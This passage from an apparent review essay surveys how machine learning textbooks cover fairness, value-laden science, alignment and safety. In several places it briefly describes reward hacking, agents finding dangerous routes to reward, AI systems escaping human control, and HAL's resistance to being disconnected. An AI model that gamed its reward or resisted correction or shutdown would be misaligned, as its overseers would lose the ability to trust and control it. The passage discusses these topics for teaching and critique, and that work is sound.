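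LaCroix and Prince conclude that choosing a fairness criterion requires a value judgement, and the arithmetic supports this. They also point out that separation cannot detect bias in the recorded outcomes. Police in the United States have arrested and jailed Black people more often than white people, so the records used to predict reoffending are already biased. A model could satisfy separation perfectly on those records and still be unfair, because the criterion treats the recorded outcomes as correct.

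Prince gives students two programming notebooks for practice, one on reducing bias and one on explainability. Neither covers outer or inner alignment.

### Misuse and the face-analysis case

A system can also cause harm by doing exactly what its user wants. LaCroix and Prince's examples include autonomous weapons, disinformation, fraud, and authoritarian states' use of face recognition to find protesters. On privacy, they describe how a graduate student identified the Massachusetts governor's supposedly anonymous health records in 1997 by comparing them with public voter rolls.

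These examples complicate the case for transparency, because publishing how a system works informs criminals as well as users. In one discussion problem, students argue both for and against the open-source culture of deep learning. LaCroix and Prince also cover wider social issues, including copyright, emissions, lost jobs, concentrated power and "moral deskilling", in which people who leave moral decisions to machines get worse at making them.

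The case study is a 2018 paper which reported that neural networks could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. LaCroix and Prince object that the training images were mostly of white people, that the researchers took photographs and labels from a dating website, and that the model seems to have picked up on grooming and presentation rather than facial structure. They also call the paper's title an overstatement and warn that governments could use such a model to persecute gay people.

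The technical objection does little to reduce that last danger, because a government could persecute people on the basis of their grooming, and even an inaccurate model could get people arrested. LaCroix and Prince say that such a model does nothing to benefit the people it classifies, and that the most important question is whether research serves the community it concerns. A defender of the study might answer that it warns people what others could infer from their photographs. That would justify careful disclosure, but not the headline-seeking that LaCroix and Prince criticise.

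### Can machine learning be value-free?

LaCroix and Prince identify four stages at which scientists' values can affect their work: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis and applying the result. Few people deny that values matter at the first and last stages. The value-free ideal holds that scientists should keep moral and political values out of the middle two.

LaCroix and Prince's main argument against the value-free ideal concerns inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when generalising from examples. Training data cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so any prediction might be wrong, however large the dataset. Accepting a prediction therefore means judging that wrongly accepting it would be less harmful than wrongly rejecting it.

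The same prediction can lead to different decisions depending on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a network gives a scan a 20 per cent chance of showing a tumour. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as ordering an unnecessary follow-up, the doctor should order a follow-up whenever the chance is above 10 per cent, so this patient should get one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50 per cent and the patient doesn't need one.

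The strongest reply is that researchers can report the 20 per cent and leave the decision to the doctor and the patient. Values then affect what people do with the prediction, but not the prediction itself. This reply suits deep learning well because the classifiers in Prince's book output probabilities.

LaCroix and Prince could answer that the 20 per cent may be wrong, especially for patients unlike those in the training data. Someone has to decide how much testing is enough before doctors rely on the figure, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. This is a good answer, but it shows only that values affect how much evidence researchers should demand. They go further and write that models are useful precisely because they are value-laden. A thermometer is useful because people care about fevers, but its reading does not depend on anyone's values. The fairness criteria are a better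 example, since whoever chooses one builds a value judgement into the model.

### Collective action and the discussion problems

LaCroix and Prince call responsible research a collective action problem because the best outcome requires cooperation that may not be in any individual's interest. For instance, a researcher who turns down a harmful project may lose the work to someone less scrupulous. They recommend communicating results carefully, encouraging diversity and involving the communities a technology will affect. These suggestions are sensible, but they mostly rely on voluntary good conduct, which a collective action problem discourages. Earlier in the chapter, LaCroix and Prince doubt that dozens of published sets of AI ethics principles will work, because the principles are not binding, but they do not go on to consider binding rules as a solution.

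The chapter ends with 13 problems, most of them for discussion. In Problem 21.2, students adapt Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to alignment. An answer could use the chess agent as an example, since captures are a reasonable sign of strength among players trying to win but a poor one for an agent trying to capture pieces. In Problem 21.5, students consider whether a computer scientist who publishes a paper or code is responsible for its later misuse.

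### Existential risk

Prince discusses the risk of people losing control of AI in chapter 1, where he lists existential risk among five ethical concerns and urges great caution about building systems more capable than people. In the most pessimistic case, he writes, "we will be unable to control it or even understand its motives". The discussion is one paragraph long, and he does not explain how people might lose control. Chapter 21 has no section on the subject.

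Chapter 21 covers much of what such an explanation would need, including flawed objectives, systems that learn something other than what their designers intended, and networks nobody understands. LaCroix and Prince leave out Russell's further premises that a wrong objective does more damage in a more capable machine and that people may not get a second try. LaCroix already knew the subject, having included a subsection on controlling superintelligent systems in the 2022 paper.

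A class could still reach the topic through problem 21.12, on the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Students must discuss the authors' motivations, the public reaction and what a pause would mean, then relate the episode to collective action.

The August 2024 online version still has the paragraph in chapter 1 and no section on loss of control in chapter 21. Prince's February 2026 release of the book's online materials still covers chapters 1 to 21. He told RBC Borealis that he plans a second edition and invited readers with strong opinions about what it should cover to contact him.

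## Machine learning textbooks that say little or nothing about safety

Many students learn machine learning from textbooks that, unlike Prince's, have no chapter on ethics. Searching these books for the obvious words can give a misleading picture of what they leave out. In language processing, "alignment" can mean pairing the letters of two strings or the words of a sentence with their translations. The index of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) lists five sections under "fairness", but at least two of them are about search procedures that must not ignore any option forever. An author can also warn about a badly chosen objective without using any of the current terms.

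### Five widely used books

*Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) introduces the field to students and practitioners. Its 20 chapters run from linear algebra to deep generative models, and no chapter title mentions safety, ethics or fairness. The closest it comes to discussing safety is a section on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network gives a different answer. In the book's illustration, a network labels a photograph "panda" with 58 per cent confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99 per cent confidence. The book notes that adversarial examples matter for computer security, but says that subject is beyond the chapter's scope and moves on to using them in training so that networks generalise better.

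In a later chapter, they point out that blocking a legitimate email is much worse than letting spam through, so a measure that weights a filter's mistakes by severity may be better than its error rate. They present this as ordinary engineering, but it is advice about making an objective match what people want.

Gareth James, Daniela Witten and colleagues (2021) also have no chapter on these subjects in the second edition of *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*. One of their examples predicts which credit card customers will default. A classifier that flags anyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent misses 252 of the 333 defaulters. Lowering the threshold to 20 per cent cuts that to 138, but the number of reliable customers it wrongly flags rises from 23 to 235. They advise choosing the threshold based on knowledge such as the cost of default, which the bank bears. Their readers already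 have the mathematics to check whether the classifier satisfies separation, the fairness criterion in Prince's book, because they would only need to calculate the same figures separately for two groups of customers. In another credit data set, the second edition replaces gender and ethnicity with home ownership and region, which avoids a dubious example but also removes an obvious opportunity to discuss why it is dubious.

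In the preface to *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts*, Christopher Bishop and Hugh Bishop (2024) acknowledge that deep learning can cause harm through misuse or by accident. They leave out ethical and social questions because they consider them too important and complex for a technical textbook to treat properly, and they urge readers to study responsible use alongside the technology.

These textbooks still teach a method relevant to safety, the reject option, which lets a classifier pass uncertain cases to a person. Suppose any wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 1 and a doctor's check carries a loss of 0.1. The program should then classify a scan itself only if it is at least 90 per cent sure. Unlike Russell's photo labeller, however, the program treats the loss from each mistake as known.

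Kevin Murphy (2022) teaches the reject option too, in *Probabilistic Machine Learning: An Introduction*, and discusses alignment in a few paragraphs near the end of the first chapter, under the heading "Caveats". He describes reward hacking, in which a machine optimises the reward it was given and people then realise that the reward left out something they cared about. He calls this part of the wider alignment problem and cites *Human Compatible* for the idea of inferring the reward from human behaviour. He adds that copying past behaviour too closely may be undesirable, and that the available data may be biased. This discussion isn't apparent from the chapter titles, and it is only a passing mention because the book has no chapter on reinforcement learning in which students could try inferring rewards from behaviour.

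Sutton and Barto (2018) go further in chapter 3 of *Reinforcement Learning*, where they tell designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They recommend rewarding a chess program only for winning, not for taking pieces. LaCroix and Prince later used nearly the same example to illustrate outer alignment.

They return to the problem in section 17.4, "Designing Reward Signals", where they warn that agents can find unexpected and sometimes dangerous ways to obtain reward. They outline several remedies. A designer can start with an easy version of the task and gradually make it harder, or infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. A program can also search for a reward automatically, judging each candidate by how well an agent trained on it achieves the designer's actual goal. In section 17.6, on the future of AI, they discuss warnings that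 AI threatens humanity and suggest adapting methods from control engineering to make it acceptably safe for agents to learn in the physical world.

Perhaps few students get that far. Sutton and Barto recommend the first ten chapters as the core of a one-semester course, and the two sections begin on pages 469 and 475. Some teachers use these sections. Hahsler's lecture *Reward Engineering*, at Southern Methodist University, starts from section 17.4.

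| Book | Passing mention | Separate discussion | Technical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Security risk of adversarial examples; unequal costs of errors | None | Adversarial training, mainly to improve generalisation |
| James and colleagues | Cost of missed defaults | None | Choosing a threshold by cost |
| Bishop and Bishop | Reasons for leaving ethics out | None | Reject option |
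| Murphy | Reward hacking and alignment | None | Reject option |
| Sutton and Barto | Chess program that captures pieces but loses | Sections 17.4 and 17.6 | Reward design and inverse reinforcement learning, in outline |

The books differ more than their chapter titles suggest. The methods in the last column mostly deal with error and uncertainty in prediction, and only Sutton and Barto connect their methods to the danger of a wrong objective.

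### Books that make room for the subject

The first edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook had one short section near the end, *Social and Ethical Consequences*, in which they wrote that they could only "skim the surface" of the issues. The second edition kept the section and the disclaimer. In the third edition, in 2023, they added a chapter on social impact and a section on the subject at the end of every chapter.

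The new chapter covers work, transport, sustainability, ethics and governance, and its section on human-centred AI includes the alignment problem and superintelligence. The shorter sections discuss harms alongside the techniques that can cause them. The chapter on search ends with "death by GPS", in which drivers follow directions into danger, and one of the chapters on learning ends with predictive policing.

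For reinforcement learning, as the chapter's *References and Further Reading* states, they based the section on a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper sets out five problems:

- An agent may do damage as a side effect of its task.
- It may exploit a flaw in its reward.
- People may be able to check only a small share of what it does.
- It may try something disastrous while learning by trial and error.
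- It may meet conditions unlike those it trained in.

The book's index has entries for all of these except the second, reward hacking, so the index is an unreliable guide even to a book that takes safety seriously. Students can still skip these sections and do the other exercises, but a teacher who assigns the reinforcement learning chapter also assigns its safety problems. Sutton and Barto's discussion, by contrast, comes 14 chapters after their chess example.

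Hendrycks (2025) devotes a whole textbook, *Introduction to AI safety, ethics, and society*, to the subject. He begins with four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organisations, and AI systems that escape control. He then teaches ideas from safety engineering, such as counting "nines" of reliability. A system that works 99 per cent of the time fails once in 100 uses, and each further nine makes failures ten times rarer. Later chapters cover machine ethics, collective action and governance.

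A separate book on safety can explain methods that a general textbook could only mention, but it reaches only those who choose it or whose teachers assign it. Hendrycks's book has a Dewey number beginning with 174, for professional ethics, while Sutton and Barto's begins with 006.3, for artificial intelligence, so a library that follows those numbers will shelve the two books apart.

### "Alignment" in a language-model textbook

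The August 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) has no chapter called safety or ethics, but the book's drafts have used "alignment" in the modern sense for some time. In an earlier draft, Jurafsky and Martin explain that language models can give dangerous medical advice, abuse their users and repeat stereotypes, partly because developers first train them to predict words, an objective that does not match people's need for helpful and harmless answers. They use "model alignment" for further training on examples of instructions and on human preferences, which is meant to correct this.

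The word "alignment" therefore covers both a safety problem and a training technique, but the problem is narrower than Russell's. Jurafsky and Martin's examples are harmful answers, whereas Russell is concerned with capable machines that resist correction. A developer can also complete every stage of what the textbook calls alignment without achieving it in Russell's sense. A student who learns only the technique might think it solves the problem.

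Jurafsky and Martin have dropped the word "alignment" from their chapter's title. The January 2025 draft was called "Model Alignment, Prompting, and In-Context Learning". By August 2025 the title was "Post-training: Instruction Tuning, Alignment, and Test-Time Compute", and in August 2026 it was "Post-training". That name describes the stage better, because developers now use later training to improve reasoning as well as behaviour, so the change need not mean that Jurafsky and Martin have lost interest in safety. The 2025 drafts also had a section on ethical and safety issues in another chapter, and half a chapter of the 2026 draft covers interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. A planned chapter on agents, where Russell's concerns would fit most naturally, is still unwritten.

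Both 2025 versions open with a quotation from Arthur C. Clarke in which an astronaut threatens to disconnect HAL, a computer that kills most of its ship's crew, unless it obeys his instructions. The quotation works as a joke about instruction tuning, the chapter's subject, but it also describes the off-switch problem, which instruction tuning does not solve.

### Surveys of textbooks and courses

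*Analysis of Motivations in Machine Learning Textbooks*, a paper by Malik, Richardson and colleagues for the AAAI-26 conference, examines how the introductions to ten free online textbooks published between 1997 and 2025 motivate their readers. Two researchers marked passages with 14 codes, such as applications, current successes, humour and reassurance, and counted how often each occurred per 1,000 words. None of the codes is for safety or ethics, so the counts don't measure how much the introductions discuss either.

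The code closest to safety is "field-wide problems", which ranges from 0 to 4.6 instances per 1,000 words. It combines bias with technical matters such as reproducibility and generalisation. Malik and colleagues' example from the highest-scoring book, published in 2016, is the difficulty of turning people's tacit knowledge into a form computers can use, which has little to do with safety. A book could therefore score high without mentioning any danger, or score zero despite having a long chapter on ethics at the end.

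Reading only introductions also favours books that raise the subject early. Murphy's caveats are in the first chapter, but Sutton and Barto's sections on reward design and the future of AI are in the last. Malik and colleagues also left out commercial textbooks and withheld the names of the ten they used, so readers cannot easily check the rest of each book. The figures therefore cannot be used to measure how much textbooks teach about safety, though none of this is a fault in a study of motivation.

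*AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) covers courses rather than textbooks. The researchers collected 3,395 public syllabuses in computer science and related subjects from India's top 100 engineering institutions and found substantive AI ethics content in 75, or 2.2 per cent. Of those 75, 60 per cent gave the subject a single session and 7 per cent, about five courses, were devoted entirely to it. Privacy, law and data governance appeared in 42 per cent of the 75, and safety and robustness in 16 per cent, or about 12 courses.

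The total behind the 2.2 per cent figure includes computing courses unrelated to AI, such as databases, so the share among AI courses alone must be higher. On the other hand, Mittal and colleagues suspect that their sample over-represents teachers who are comfortable publishing their materials. The breakdown within the 75 courses is more informative because it shows that even teachers who include ethics usually give it very little time.

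### Why authors leave the subject out

Publication date explains part of this lack of coverage. LaCroix and Prince (2023) write in *Deep Learning and Ethics* that the machine learning conference NeurIPS rejected a workshop on fairness in 2013 for lack of material, and that AI ethics took off only in 2016. Goodfellow and colleagues published that year, when there was hardly a settled body of work on fairness to include. Poole and Mackworth's expansion fits this account, as does Sutton and Barto's statement that the discussion of societal impacts was new to their second edition. But Russell and Norvig had discussed wrong objectives at some length in 2009, and Bishop and Bishop left ethics out in 2024, when material was no longer scarce.

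A textbook that covers only the mathematics can reasonably leave out job losses or autonomous weapons. It has less reason to leave out fairness criteria, which are statements about conditional probability, or the off-switch game, whose main proof takes a few lines. James and colleagues could have added a fairness exercise to their credit card default example without new mathematics. Even a strictly technical book has to choose what its examples optimise, and LaCroix and Prince's argument against value-free science is strongest when applied to that choice.

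Bishop and Bishop's stated reason is closer to a division of labour, in which ethics deserves fuller treatment elsewhere. Separate courses do exist. Barocas and Hardt say in *About the book* that their textbook on fairness in machine learning grew out of separate courses that its three authors taught in 2017. A specialist can teach the subject better than a machine learning lecturer with one spare week. However, the arrangement fails if students never take the other course, and the Indian sample contained very few such courses. It also suits some topics better than others. A philosopher can teach the ethics of surveillance without the details of an algorithm, but students can understand reward hacking most easily while they are learning how to choose a reward.

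Some authors might also stay silent because they doubt the risks. None of the five books' authors gives that reason, and Sutton's work suggests that a book's coverage is a poor guide to its author's views. According to a critic's essay, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a later piece by Sutton and David Silver treats controlling powerful reinforcement learning agents as a straightforward problem that they already know how to solve in outline. Yet Sutton and Barto's book has more on the dangers of badly designed rewards than any of the other four.

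The contents page of *Deep Learning* (2016) gives no sign of an interest in safety, but two of its co-authors later contributed to or endorsed publications that address it. Goodfellow wrote the deep learning chapter for the fourth edition of AIMA, which introduces value alignment in its opening pages. Bengio endorsed *Human Compatible* as essential reading in 2019 and later chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment of AI risks backed by more than 30 governments.
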